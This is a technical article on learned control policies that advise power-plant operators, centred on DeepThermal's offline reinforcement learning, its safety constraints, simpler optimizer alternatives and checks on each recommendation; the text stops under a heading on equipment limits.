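# Learned control policies as advisers to operators in power plants and other critical infrastructure

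## What a control adviser does in a power plant

A control adviser is software that reads a plant's live measurements, calculates settings that should make the plant run better, and shows them to the operators in the control room, who decide whether to apply them. Coal-fired power stations have used such software since the 1990s. Newer systems calculate the settings with a learned policy, which is a function, fitted to data, that takes the state of the plant and returns control settings.

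DeepThermal is a Chinese system whose policy was trained by offline reinforcement learning, that is, from stored records, without trying actions on the real plant. In *DeepThermal* (2021), Zhan, Xu and colleagues report its use in four large coal-fired plants, where operators adjust the boiler by hand based on its recommendations.

From 2004 to 2007, the software company NeuCo developed and tested neural-network optimizers at the Baldwin Energy Complex in Illinois, which has three coal-fired units of nearly 600 megawatts each. The US Department of Energy partly funded the work. Some of the optimizers adjusted the controls themselves, while others only gave advice (James, McDermott and colleagues, *Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex*, 2008).

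### How a coal-fired unit runs

A unit is one boiler with its turbine and generator. Coal drops from feeders into mills, which grind it to powder. Warm "primary" air carries the powder to the burners, and the mix of hot and cold air sets the temperature of this stream. Powder and "secondary" air enter the furnace at 20 to 48 points, depending on the design, and valves at those points shape the flames into one large fireball in the middle. The pressure inside the furnace has to stay slightly below the pressure outside so that hot gas does not leak out. The heat turns water into high-pressure steam, which drives the turbine. Zhan and colleagues count 70 to 100 major control variables across these stages.

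Automatic controllers make most of the adjustments in a power plant. An operator enters the desired output in megawatts, and the control system uses the boiler designer's curves to bring the mills, fans and air dampers to roughly the right settings. Many controllers hold a measurement, such as the oxygen level in the flue gas, at a target value called a setpoint despite disturbances.

The curves set the totals, but operators still decide how to split the coal between the upper and lower burners, how much air to give each burner, and how much air to add above the flames to finish the burning. Engineers call these adjustments bias or trim settings because each is an offset from the value that the curve gives. James and colleagues report that operators at Baldwin had changed these settings only occasionally, based on what they had noticed after earlier changes, and that the settings mostly stayed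 the same for a whole shift.

Excess oxygen, the oxygen left in the flue gas after combustion, is an example of a setting that is hard to optimize. It indicates how much more air the furnace received than the coal needed. With too little air, some carbon leaves unburned in the ash and some leaves as carbon monoxide. With too much, the furnace loses heat up the stack in the extra air, and the flame tends to form more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a regulated pollutant. The best level changes with the load, the coal, the soot on the boiler tubes and the wear of the equipment. It also depends on the other settings, so an operator cannot optimize them by tuning each one separately.

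### Efficiency and heat rate

Boiler efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that ends up in the steam. Zhan and colleagues, who use the term combustion efficiency, put most modern units between 90% and 94%. Much of the rest leaves in hot exhaust gas or unburned carbon. Heat rate is the fuel energy used per kilowatt-hour of electricity produced, so lower is better. It covers the whole unit, including the turbine. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so a unit that turns 38% of its fuel energy into electricity has a heat rate of about 9,500 kilojoules per kilowatt-hour.

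On the afternoon of 18 July 2020, operators at the Langfang plant ran a unit at 200 megawatts and adjusted it following DeepThermal's recommendations. In about an hour, its efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%. The exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C over the test, which is consistent with the efficiency gain, since less heat was going up the stack.

The rise is 0.65 percentage points, but the fuel saving is a slightly different number. A boiler that has to put a fixed amount of heat *Q* into the steam at efficiency *η* burns fuel worth *Q*/*η*. The ratio of fuel burned after the change to fuel burned before it is then

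0.9334 / 0.9399 = 0.9931,

a saving of about 0.69%. If the turbine performs as before, the heat rate falls in the same proportion, from 9,500 to about 9,434 in the example above. The sum assumes constant load and unchanged coal. It also takes the highest efficiency of a single test, and a plant would save that much over a year only if the gain lasted.

Gains of this size are normal for the field. At Baldwin, James and colleagues estimated an average heat-rate improvement of 0.67% to 0.7%, less than half of the 1.5% they had aimed for. They attributed the shortfall mainly to having put lower NOx and stable combustion ahead of fuel economy. Zhan and colleagues estimate that even half a percentage point of efficiency on a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

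### Where the adviser sits

Plant control has several layers. Field devices are the lowest layer, made up of sensors and the actuators that move valves and dampers. Local controllers run individual loops, such as one that holds a pressure steady. The distributed control system (DCS) sits above them and consists of the plant's ordinary control computers and the screens operators use to run the plant. Most plants also keep a historian, a database of past readings.

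The protection system is separate equipment that shuts down the plant, or part of it, when a safety limit is crossed, for example by cutting off the fuel when the flame goes out. It acts without operator approval, and an adviser has no reason to write data to it.

An adviser needs to read from the DCS or the historian but doesn't need to write to either. GNOCIS, a boiler optimizer, already ran on its own workstation in the 1990s, networked to the control system (Sorge, Menzies and Stallings, *GNOCIS a Tool for Continuous Combustion Optimization of Utility Boilers*, 1996). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in six other countries, recommends that plants push data out to AI systems and give those systems no standing access back in. A plant can show the advice on a separate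 monitor to avoid opening a path into the DCS, but showing it on the DCS's own screens requires a narrow one for the displayed numbers.

Even without write access, an adviser can cause harm, because an operator can type in a wrong number it recommends. But every change passes first through a person and then through whatever limits the DCS already enforces. If neither stops a bad change, the protection system is still in place.

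The path of a single recommendation, with invented figures, looks like this:

1. Sensors report the state of the boiler, including 3.4% oxygen in the flue gas, and the DCS collects the readings.
2. The adviser's computer takes a copy, cleans it and condenses it. For DeepThermal, Zhan and colleagues reduced more than 800 sensors to between 100 and 170 values. Staff type in what no sensor measures, such as the chemistry of the coal.
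3. The policy returns a full set of recommended settings. One of them is 52% open for a secondary-air damper that now stands at 45%.
4. The screen shows both numbers, with a colour if the deviation (the difference between them, here seven points) is large.
5. The operator considers what the policy may not know. Perhaps a mill is about to go out of service, or a fitter has reported that this damper sticks.
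6. If the move looks sound, the operator enters 52% in the DCS, and the DCS drives the damper.
7. The flame changes, the sensors register it, and the next recommendation starts from the new state.

### Shadow, advisory and closed-loop mode

The same policy can run in three ways, and the sequence above describes only one of them.

| Mode | Who changes the setting | What happens if nobody responds |
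|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nobody on the policy's account; it runs on live data, but operators do not see its recommendations | The plant runs as it would have without the policy |
| Advisory | The operator | The present settings stay, and the next recommendation replaces the last |
| Closed-loop | The system itself, within limits, while an operator can switch it off | The change goes ahead |

The right-hand column matters most in practice because an operator who is busy with an alarm rejects advice by default in advisory mode and accepts it by default in closed-loop mode. Much of the literature on automation uses "human in the loop" to mean advisory mode. For example, *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of industrial systems, describes software that recommends actions and an operator who keeps the final authority to evaluate and execute them.

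A plant can combine closed-loop control with advice. Baldwin's combustion optimizer adjusted fuel and air settings in closed loop and also recommended useful actions that it could not take itself. Two other products there, which looked for failing equipment and lost efficiency, were almost entirely advisory.

### Why plants choose advisory mode

The usual reason for leaving the decision with the operator is that no model covers everything that can happen in a boiler. Parts of the furnace are too hot for sensors, so even a good policy works from incomplete measurements, and its training records may hold few examples of a rare fault. *Digital Strategies for Power Plant Optimization*, a Power Magazine article by staff of Radix, an engineering company that builds advisers, argues that keeping the operator in charge avoids a failure that the model did not include. It also gives the plant a long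 trial of the software's reliability before anyone considers automating the decision.

Another reason is that operators are responsible for safety and the condition of the equipment as well as fuel economy. CISA says humans remain responsible for functional safety whatever tools they use. It urges caution with AI that acts directly on the controls, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Operators who make each change themselves at least know what has changed.

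Optimizers can be hard to trust because they sometimes recommend settings that make no sense to people who know the machine. *Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning* (2025) identifies such recommendations as a barrier to using optimizers in gas-fired plants. In advisory mode, an operator can reject a strange recommendation at no risk, or try a small part of it and watch the result.

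Advisory mode is also easier to install. Closed-loop control requires new logic in the DCS, and engineers prefer to add it while the unit is shut down. Baldwin's third unit was in the middle of a record run of more than 370 days, so work on the optimizer was delayed until an outage.

### What it costs

The main drawback of having operators carry out an adviser's recommendations is the attention it takes. Baldwin's combustion optimizer typically adjusted between 25 and 50 settings in small steps every few minutes. If 25 settings each moved once in five minutes, an operator working by hand would have to make 300 entries an hour on top of the normal work of the shift. An adviser for human use therefore has to recommend fewer and larger moves, which loses some of the benefit.

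In 2016, an AI system began recommending cooling settings to operators in Google's data centres. The operators told the developers that they had learned better practices from it, such as spreading the load over more machines, but that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the closed-loop system that followed, which sent new settings automatically every five minutes. The developers confined this system to a narrower operating range for safety, accepting smaller energy savings as a result.

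The longest record from power plants is discouraging for optimizers that only advise operators. *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a review by EPRI, the American utilities' research institute, estimated that optimizers had been installed on 280 to 300 US coal-fired units but were still used on only 100 to 130, all in closed loop, where the optimizer changes the settings itself. About 65 of the abandoned systems came from one company, Ultramax, and had never run in closed loop. They stopped working once plant engineers no longer attended to them.

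That is weaker evidence against advisory mode than it looks. A competitor, Pegasus, had bought Ultramax and started no new projects with its software, which may explain part of the loss. EPRI also extrapolated from contacts with 15 utilities. Closed-loop products lost users too, with between 30% and 50% of the plants that had bought software from the two leading neural-network suppliers no longer using it. Some had installed new pollution controls and did not want to pay for recalibration. At others, the one engineer who looked after the system had moved to another job. The review supports the conclusion that advice needs continuing effort from someone at the plant, and that this effort is easily lost.

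The other drawback is delay. A recommendation suits the plant's conditions when it is calculated, and those conditions change quickly while a unit is changing load. Taber International's *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping*, the report of a US project that ran from 2019 to 2023, deals with these periods. The project's engineers coupled the neural network to automatic predictive controls.

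Advisory mode therefore suits decisions that are few and slow. At the University of Massachusetts in Amherst, an adviser built by Radix compares live conditions with 150 scenarios simulated in advance and recommends which boilers, turbines and fuels to use. Radix says this saves about $900,000 a year, or 3% of operating cost. A person can easily act on such advice. Following DeepThermal's advice takes more work, because it recommends 30 to 50 values even after its developers merged similar controls. An operator can keep up in the conditions of its published tests, which lasted from one to about two hours at fairly steady load.

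## Training a policy from plant records

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize a total score over time. The software usually learns by trial and error, taking an action, measuring the result and adjusting the policy. That is unacceptable in a power plant, where a bad trial could shut down or damage the unit. Many developers train in a simulator instead, but Zhan and colleagues judged that no simulator of a large boiler could be accurate enough, because the process is so complex and sensors cover only part of it. DeepThermal therefore learns offline, from the log of what operators did and what happened next.

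A log contains only the settings operators chose, so a model fitted to it can be wrong about other settings. Suppose operators always kept a damper between 30% and 60% open. The model will still return a prediction for 90%, and that prediction may be far too optimistic, since no record contradicts it. Training looks for the settings with the highest predicted value, so it then pushes the policy towards 90%. Trial and error would expose the mistake at the first attempt, but in offline training it stays in the policy. Researchers call this problem distributional shift. *HOFLON* (2025), a study of start-ups and product changes in process plants, describes it as the difficulty of valuing combinations of state and action that the historical data do not contain. Much of DeepThermal's design is intended to limit this problem.

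### The problem in words and symbols

Zhan and colleagues treat combustion as a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process a system moves in steps, and its next state depends only on the present state and the present action. "Constrained" means that the policy must also keep a running cost under a limit. For DeepThermal the parts are:

- The state *s* holds the chemistry of the coal and the sensor readings, such as temperatures, pressures, and air and water flows.
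- The action *a* is a full set of control positions, such as those of valves and baffles, all on continuous scales.
- The transition function *T* gives the probability of each possible next state, given *s* and *a*. Nobody knows it exactly for a real boiler.
- The reward is *r* = 0.8 × *Effi* + 0.2 × *Emi*, where *Effi* is combustion efficiency and *Emi* is the reduction in NOx.
- The costs are penalties for missing the required load or for letting pressures and temperatures leave their permitted ranges. Experts choose weights that add them up into one combined cost *c*.
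- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.

The task is to find the policy π that

maximizes *R*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], subject to *C*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *l*.

E is the average over everything that might happen while the plant follows the policy, the sums run over all future steps *t*, and *l* is the cost limit. The developers set γ to 0.99 in their tests on standard benchmarks. With 30-second steps, a reward 50 minutes away would then have about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

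The developers chose a weight of 0.8 to reflect the priorities of the plants, many of which put efficiency first. A plant close to its NOx permit limit would need a different weight. The exact tradeoff between NOx and efficiency also depends on how the developers scaled the two terms, which the paper does not report.

### The records

The developers trained each plant's models on one to two years of that plant's data. They left out older records because worn or replaced equipment responds differently, and continued wear later makes retraining necessary. They merged sensors that monitor a similar state and controls that operate in the same way, which left the policy with 100 to 170 state values and 30 to 50 actions. They then resampled the data to equal steps of 20 to 30 seconds. A year contains about 1.05 million 30-second steps, which is consistent with the 1 to 2 million records they report.

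The variety of settings recorded at each load matters more for training than the number of records. At Baldwin, operators mostly left the trim settings alone for a whole shift, and eight hours of such operation would yield 960 records of almost the same combination.

Operators' habits can also bias a model. If operators open a damper whenever carbon monoxide rises, the log will show open dampers together with high carbon monoxide, and a model may wrongly learn that opening the damper raises carbon monoxide. Deliberate tests, in which engineers change one setting and hold the others constant, separate the damper's effect from the operators' response much better than ordinary operation does.

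### The learned simulator

DeepThermal first fits a simulator of the combustion process to the log, to supplement the limited data and let the policy go beyond the operators' fixed habits. Given a state and an action, the simulator predicts the next state, reward and cost.

The simulator is a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one time step to the next, and its layout follows the plant's. One block handles the coal mills and outside conditions such as air temperature and coal chemistry. Its memory feeds a second block for the furnace, whose memory feeds a third for the steam circuit. A change at the mills can therefore affect the predicted steam only through the furnace, as in the real unit. Zhan and colleagues say this layout makes up for some of the missing measurements.

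Predicting a single step is fairly easy because little changes in half a minute. But errors grow when the simulator works from its own earlier predictions, so the developers used three techniques to limit this. They trained the network to predict 10 steps (3 to 5 minutes) from 20 steps of history (7 to 10 minutes). They replaced some of the recorded inputs with the network's own outputs, so that it learned to work from imperfect data. They also added random noise to the inputs and reduced it as training went on.

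In a comparison with four standard forecasting methods, the simulator had the smallest errors. Its mean absolute error was 0.00155, against 0.025 for an ordinary recurrent network. The paper's root-mean-square errors can't be right as labelled, because for four of the five methods they are smaller than the mean absolute error, which is impossible for the same predictions. They are probably mean squared errors. If so, taking the square root reduces the simulator's advantage over the recurrent network on this measure from a factor of 2.6 to about 1.6 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

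A bigger limitation is that recorded data can only test the simulator's predictions for actions that operators took, but the policy depends on the simulator most for combinations of actions they did not try.

### How MORE trains the policy

An algorithm called MORE ("model-based offline RL with restrictive exploration") uses the log and the simulator to train the policy, along with several other networks. Two reward critics each estimate the total discounted reward that will follow an action, and a cost critic does the same for the cost. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress records and rebuild them, estimates how common a state-action pair is in the log.

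The policy and the critics first train on real records alone, which gives them a sensible starting point. In the plant systems, MORE then ran for a million rounds, each of which goes as follows:

1. **Draw real records.** MORE takes a random batch of 256 from the log.
2. **Simulate.** From each recorded state, the current policy picks an action and the simulator predicts the result. This can continue for several steps.
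3. **Filter by sensitivity.** MORE adds small random disturbances to the simulator's input and measures how much the output varies. If the variance *u* exceeds a threshold, it discards the simulated step.
4. **Sort by density.** The autoencoder gives each remaining step a score *p* for how closely it resembles the log. Steps above a threshold *l*ₚ count as positive samples and the rest as negative.
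5. **Penalize.** Positive samples keep their reward. For negative samples, MORE divides the reward by 1 + κ(*l*ₚ − *p*), where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5, the benchmark value, a sample that falls 0.2 below the threshold loses half its reward.
6. **Mix.** Real records, positive samples and negative samples go into one training batch.
7. **Update the critics.** Each critic moves towards the immediate reward or cost plus its discounted estimate for the next state. For reward, MORE uses the lower of the two critics' estimates, because learned values tend to come out too high.
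8. **Update the policy and the price of cost.** The policy shifts towards actions with a high value of *Q*ᵣ − λ(*Q*꜀ − *l*), where *Q*ᵣ is the lower reward estimate and *Q*꜀ the cost estimate. The Lagrange multiplier λ works as a price. When the average estimated cost is above *l*, λ rises and cost weighs more in the next round. When it is below, λ falls, but never under zero.

MORE uses one filter to remove simulated samples that look unreliable and another to penalize those that look unusual. Removing every unusual sample would waste good information, because a simulator can be accurate where data are thin if the underlying pattern is simple. Earlier methods that penalized all simulated data, or that kept the policy close to the operators' behaviour, had trouble improving on the operators.

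Low sensitivity does not prove accuracy, though. A network can return a smooth, stable but wrong answer in a region without data, and such a sample would pass step 3. Only the density penalty would then limit its effect, by reducing the reward without removing the sample.

Setting the thresholds also takes judgement. Each is a percentile of the values that MORE computes across the real log. In tests on a simulated running robot, a loose sensitivity threshold (the 70th percentile) worked better when the data were varied and the simulator learned well, while a strict one (the 40th) worked better when the simulator was poor. An engineer therefore needs some idea of the simulator's quality before choosing. Zhan and colleagues do not give the thresholds they used for the boilers.

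On six standard data sets from simulated walking and running robots, MORE scored highest of seven methods on two, came within about 10% of the best score on three, and scored well below the best on the sixth. MORE was competitive for its time, but these tests are weak evidence of how well it would control a boiler.

### What the cost limit guarantees

The constraint *C*(π) ≤ *l* applies to an average. Suppose that a policy has a cost of 0 in 98% of the states it meets and a cost of 2 in the other 2%. The average is

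0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.04,

which passes a limit of 0.05. (The formal limit applies to the discounted total. With γ = 0.99 both figures become a hundred times larger, 4 against 5, and the policy still passes.) In a unit that runs around the clock, 2% of the time is about 29 minutes a day outside a safety constraint. The bad states may also have something in common, such as low load with wet coal, and then every recommendation in those conditions could be unsafe while the average stays fine.

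DeepThermal's version is looser still, for three reasons. It adds load, pressure and temperature penalties into one number, so a low load penalty can offset breaches of the furnace pressure limit. It averages over the states in the training batches, which may differ from those the plant will visit under the policy. And it uses the cost critic's estimate, which comes partly from the simulator. Step 5 lowers the reward of unusual samples but leaves their predicted cost unchanged, so if the simulator underestimates the pressure in a rare state, the cost critic learns the underestimate.

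The published test of the constraint used the simulated running robot, not a boiler. The constraint applied to the total torque at the robot's joints, and MORE kept that total below each of the three limits that the developers tried, 30, 40 and 50. This shows that the constraint can keep a total under a limit. Limiting the total works for torque, since using more now and less later does no harm, but it doesn't work for furnace pressure, because one large excursion can trip the unit however steady the pressure was for the rest of the day.

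*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls the first kind of guarantee statistical safety and contrasts it with hard safety, which requires the constraint to hold at every time step. Process plants typically need hard safety. Xianyuan Zhan, who led the DeepThermal work, later co-wrote *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which reaches the same conclusion and calls limits on expected cost "unacceptable to safety-critical industrial application". The paper adds that training with a Lagrange multiplier can become unstable, because an error in the policy, the critics or the multiplier affects the others.

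Setting the limit to zero looks like an easy fix, since penalties that are never negative can only average zero if every one of them is zero. But a learned cost estimate is almost never exactly zero, so hardly any policy would qualify. Zheng and colleagues replace the average with the worst case. They define a function *h* that is positive when a state breaks a constraint, and they give each state the value

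*V*(*s*) = min over policies of the largest *h* at any future step.

If *V*(*s*) is zero or less, at least one policy can keep the plant within its limits from state *s* onward. In such states, training maximizes reward using only actions after which this remains possible. In all other states, it minimizes the violation, regardless of reward. The policy in the 98% example would fail this test because its worst future cost, however rare, is 2.

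Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) build on this approach in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. They train two critics for the worst-case violation and use the more pessimistic one, which guards against the kind of underestimate that DeepThermal's single cost critic can pass on. This method and the earlier one both met the cost limits on every task tested from a standard set of benchmarks. But both still estimate *V* from a log and may mistakenly give a safe value to a state the log doesn't cover, so the guarantee holds only where the estimate is accurate. Neither paper tests its method on an industrial plant.

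DeepThermal's training constraint doesn't guarantee that any individual recommendation is safe, so a plant that uses the system needs a separate check on each output before the operator sees it.

Developers also can't determine from the log how good the finished policy is. The standard way of scoring a new policy on old records weights each recorded run by the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded actions, divided by the probability under the old one. The *Survey and Tutorial* points out that most industrial controllers always respond to the same state with the same action. If the new policy proposes anything else, the weight is zero and the run contributes nothing to the score. A policy that sets 30 to 50 continuous controls will almost never match the record exactly. The method also assumes that the plant hasn't changed since the records were made. Developers can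 compare recommendations with past practice and look for odd ones, but they have to measure any gain on the plant itself.

### Regression with an optimizer, and predictive control

Most combustion optimizers use a simpler approach. Engineers fit a model that predicts efficiency, NOx and other results from the current conditions and settings. This is ordinary regression, whether the model is a straight line or a neural network. A search routine then tries different settings in the model and returns the best:

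choose *a* to maximize *f*(*s*, *a*), subject to *a*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *a* ≤ *a*ₘₐₓ and *g*(*s*, *a*) ≤ limit.

Here *f* is the predicted benefit and *g* is a predicted quantity that must stay within bounds, such as carbon monoxide. The limit applies to each recommendation, not to an average over many. Because the prediction can be wrong, engineers can add a margin. If the model is usually within 20 parts per million of the actual value and the limit is 100, they can set the search to keep the prediction under 80.

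*Research and Application of Intelligent Combustion Optimization Control Technology* (Liu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for coal-fired boilers, combining physical models, plant experiments, statistics and machine learning with a search over the controllable settings. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) applies it to cooling records from the Frontier supercomputer, taken every ten minutes. The model predicts how much power the cooling equipment uses, and the search covers only small changes in water temperature and flow. The system also checks that each proposed state lies within the training data, limits how fast settings may change, and logs every proposed action for a reviewer.

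Distributional shift is also a problem for regression, because a search routine will find any region where the model's predictions are too optimistic, just as policy training will. An engineer can see and tighten the bounds on the search directly, whereas MORE's conservatism is encoded in the weights of a trained network.

Building physics into the model helps when data are scarce. In *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025), a physics-informed model trained on five days of data-centre records had errors within 5%, compared with 7% to 9% for a purely data-driven model. The calculated cut in emissions from optimizing with the physics-informed model was 2.5 times that from a model-free reinforcement learning method. That method learned by exploring, so the result isn't evidence against offline learning.

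Regression with an optimizer finds the best settings for present conditions but doesn't account for how a move now affects the options an hour later. Model predictive control does, by using a model to predict several steps ahead. It finds the best sequence of moves, carries out only the first, and then repeats the calculation from the new state. Engineers can impose limits at every step of the prediction.

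Zhan and colleagues reject predictive control for whole boilers because solving such a large problem at every step takes too much computing. A trained policy answers almost at once because most of its computing is done during training. That speed matters much less for an adviser, whose user needs minutes to read and enter the settings, than for a controller that acts every second. The effort of building the model is a stronger objection to predictive control. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), which tested one controller of each type for a month in an occupied house in Indiana, names engineering effort as the main obstacle to wider use of predictive control. For reinforcement learning, it names safety, the difficulty of interpreting the policy, and the amount of data needed.

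### Newer work on boilers and energy systems

The closest successor to DeepThermal is *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used only 140,000 to 180,000 records for each of two server rooms, about a tenth of what DeepThermal used. To compensate for the smaller dataset, its model incorporates the principle that the laws of motion are the same when time runs backwards, so forward and reverse predictions must agree. It also replaces the separate cost limit with a safety penalty in the reward, equal to ln(1 + exp(*T* − *T*ₘₐₓ)) for each temperature sensor in the cold aisles. This penalty rises from almost zero at 5°C below the limit to 0.69 at the limit and about 5 at 5°C above it, which discourages the policy from approaching the limit. A large enough energy saving could still outweigh the penalty.

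The system ran in closed loop for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. The data centre's operator first let it control four of the cooling units in each room, then six, then all of them. Relative to the servers' consumption, the units used 14% to 21% less energy than under ordinary controllers, and the developers observed no temperature violations. On a small 22-server test rig, the developers compared the system with ordinary control, predictive control and four other learning methods, running each for six hours at three loads. They reported that it was the most efficient and never exceeded the temperature limit, while two of the other learning methods saved energy by letting the aisle get too warm. The comparison is good evidence that offline learning can beat predictive control on real equipment, though it comes from one small rig and from the developers of the winning method.

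The newer evidence for boilers is weaker. Pu, Wu and colleagues trained a policy on the records of a boiler with just four state values and two actuators, the coal feeder and the air blower (*A Data-driven Multi-Step Temporal Difference Pretraining Framework of Deep Q-Network*, presented in October 2025). Every 20 seconds the policy raises, lowers or holds the actuators' settings. When training looked only one step ahead, the policy often made obvious mistakes, such as cutting the coal when steam was already short. Training worked best when it counted three steps of recorded reward, and 83.4% of the resulting policy's actions agreed with expert judgement.

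The paper reports a 5.8% energy saving over manual operation, but the developers calculated this from past data and leave real-time use to future work. If the figure refers to fuel, it is hard to believe for an efficient boiler. To make the same steam with 5.8% less fuel, a boiler that is 90% efficient would have to reach about 95.5%, which is above the range Zhan and colleagues give for modern power station units.

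*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) shows that calculated savings can disappear on real equipment. It studies a factory heating network in Germany with two engines that produce heat and power, a boiler and a heat store. The network's control policy was trained in a detailed physical simulator, which engineers had calibrated until its energy totals came within 5% to 6% of measurements over two days.

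| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned policy | Real plant: rules | Real plant: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation the policy cut costs by 18%. On the real network it cost slightly more than the existing rules and controlled the temperature much less well. The real tests lasted only three days each and started from different conditions, so the small difference in cost means little, but the shortfall in temperature control is harder to dismiss. DeepThermal also trains its policy partly on data from a simulator fitted only to records of past operation. DeepThermal's filters are meant to prevent this kind of failure, but no published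 test shows how well they work on a boiler.

### When the simpler method is preferable

DeepThermal's plant tests compared efficiency before and after operators followed the advice. The tests did not compare MORE with a regression model and an optimizer on the same boiler, so they can't show that reinforcement learning was needed. NeuCo's neural-network optimizers at Baldwin had achieved gains of similar size more than a decade earlier. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) found that simple rules, machine learning and optimization led to equal costs in a home energy trial.

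For an adviser at steady load, regression with an optimizer is the better starting point. Combustion responds to a new damper position within minutes, so the best settings now are mostly also the best for the next hour, and planning ahead adds little. With this approach, engineers can limit every recommendation, explain a strange one by checking the model's predictions, and change the balance between efficiency and NOx without retraining. The case for it is stronger when the log is short or operators have rarely varied the settings. No method can then learn much beyond past practice, and a few weeks of deliberate tests will help more than a better algorithm.

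Reinforcement learning or predictive control makes more sense when actions have delayed effects, such as charging a heat store before prices rise, changing load, or running a boiler in a way that slowly builds up soot. Predictive control suits plants that already have a reliable model and firm limits that must hold at every step. Offline reinforcement learning suits plants with long and varied records, many interacting controls and no such model. Engineers who choose offline reinforcement learning should first run the simpler optimizer on the same data, because only that comparison can show whether the extra complexity improves the results.

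## Checking a recommendation before it is shown

DeepThermal's filters for unreliable and unusual samples work only during training, and Zhan and colleagues report no check between the policy and the operators' screen in live use. A plant therefore has to add software that tests each recommendation before operators see it.

When a recommendation fails a test, the software can respond in four ways. It can clip a value, moving it to the nearest permitted one. It can stage a large move as several small ones. It can withhold the advice, which leaves the present settings in place. Or it can flag the advice by showing it with a warning.

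| Check | Example of a failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Are the readings valid and fresh? | The oxygen reading has not changed for ten minutes | Withhold the whole set |
| Does the state resemble the training data? | The load is lower than any in the log | Withhold the whole set |
| Is each value within limits? | The policy recommends 72% for a damper with a limit of 60% | Clip and test again, or withhold |
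| Is the step small enough? | The oxygen setpoint would fall by 0.5 points at once | Stage |
| Are the moves safe in combination? | One fan would blow more air in before another draws more gas out | Group or reorder, otherwise withhold |
| Does the advice conflict with an alarm or procedure? | Operators are taking a mill out of service | Withhold advice on the affected equipment and flag the reason |

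The order of the checks matters because later ones rely on earlier ones. For example, a carbon monoxide prediction is unreliable if it is based on a wrong oxygen reading.

### Sensor readings

The simplest tests check for readings that are too old, outside the sensor's range, frozen at one value, or changing faster than the process can. They find broken sensors but miss slow drift, which shows up only in comparison with other measurements. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from two buildings where a learned system controlled the cooling. When one chiller ran alone, the thermometer at its outlet should have agreed with the one in the shared pipe, but it did not always do so, and the readings jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. On a boiler, two oxygen probes in the same duct allow a similar comparison.

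A policy takes the whole state as its input, so one wrong reading can change every setting it recommends, including those for distant equipment. The safe response to a wrong reading is therefore to withhold all the recommended settings. Information that staff type in is an exception. Yesterday's coal analysis, for example, may still be right, so the adviser can show its recommendations with the date of the analysis.

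### Resemblance to the training data

A policy's output is less reliable when the state is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Checking each measurement against its recorded range can miss such a state, because values that are normal separately may be abnormal together, such as a load of 200 megawatts with the coal flow for 300 megawatts.

Principal component analysis can detect such mismatches. It finds the patterns in which measurements normally rise and fall together, then calculates two numbers for each new sample:

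- *T*² = Σ *t*ᵢ²/λᵢ, where *t*ᵢ is the sample's position along pattern *i* and λᵢ is the normal variance along it. A high value means that the plant has moved unusually far in a familiar direction.
- *Q* = ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖², where *z* is the sample and *ẑ* is its reconstruction from the patterns. A high value means that the measurements no longer fit together as they used to.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses this method to monitor a simulated chemical plant. It fits 23 patterns to 3,040 samples of normal operation, each with 42 values, and sets the alarm thresholds near the 99th percentile. At one sample every half minute, about 29 of a day's 2,880 normal samples would exceed such a threshold. The monitor therefore reports a fault only after three high samples in a row, which removes most false alarms but adds a minute's delay.

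In four trials, the monitor confirmed three sudden faults within two minutes. One of these, a pressure sensor reading 1.2 bar too low, raised *Q* almost at once because the pressure no longer agreed with the other measurements, while *T*² responded strongly only about half an hour later. A gradual loss of capacity in a vent valve took 8.5 minutes to detect, and an adviser relying on this check would have kept giving advice during that time.

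A policy can recommend unusual settings even in a familiar state, so the software needs to test the state and the recommended settings together. DeepThermal's autoencoder scores such pairs during training, and a plant could also run it on live recommendations.

Another approach is to train several models and measure how far their predictions differ. Gamble and Gao report that Google's data-centre system estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence. Luo and colleagues found, however, that their models often made predictions from the state alone, without using the control settings, because the building's ordinary controller had rarely varied those settings. Several models with this fault could agree closely and all be wrong. The developers checked for this fault by changing one setting in the model, such as the chiller temperature by 0.5°F, and comparing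 the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected.

If a recommendation fails this check, withholding it is much better than showing it with a warning, because the operator can't tell from a warning which of 30 numbers the model got wrong.

### Equipment limits, and the trouble with clipping

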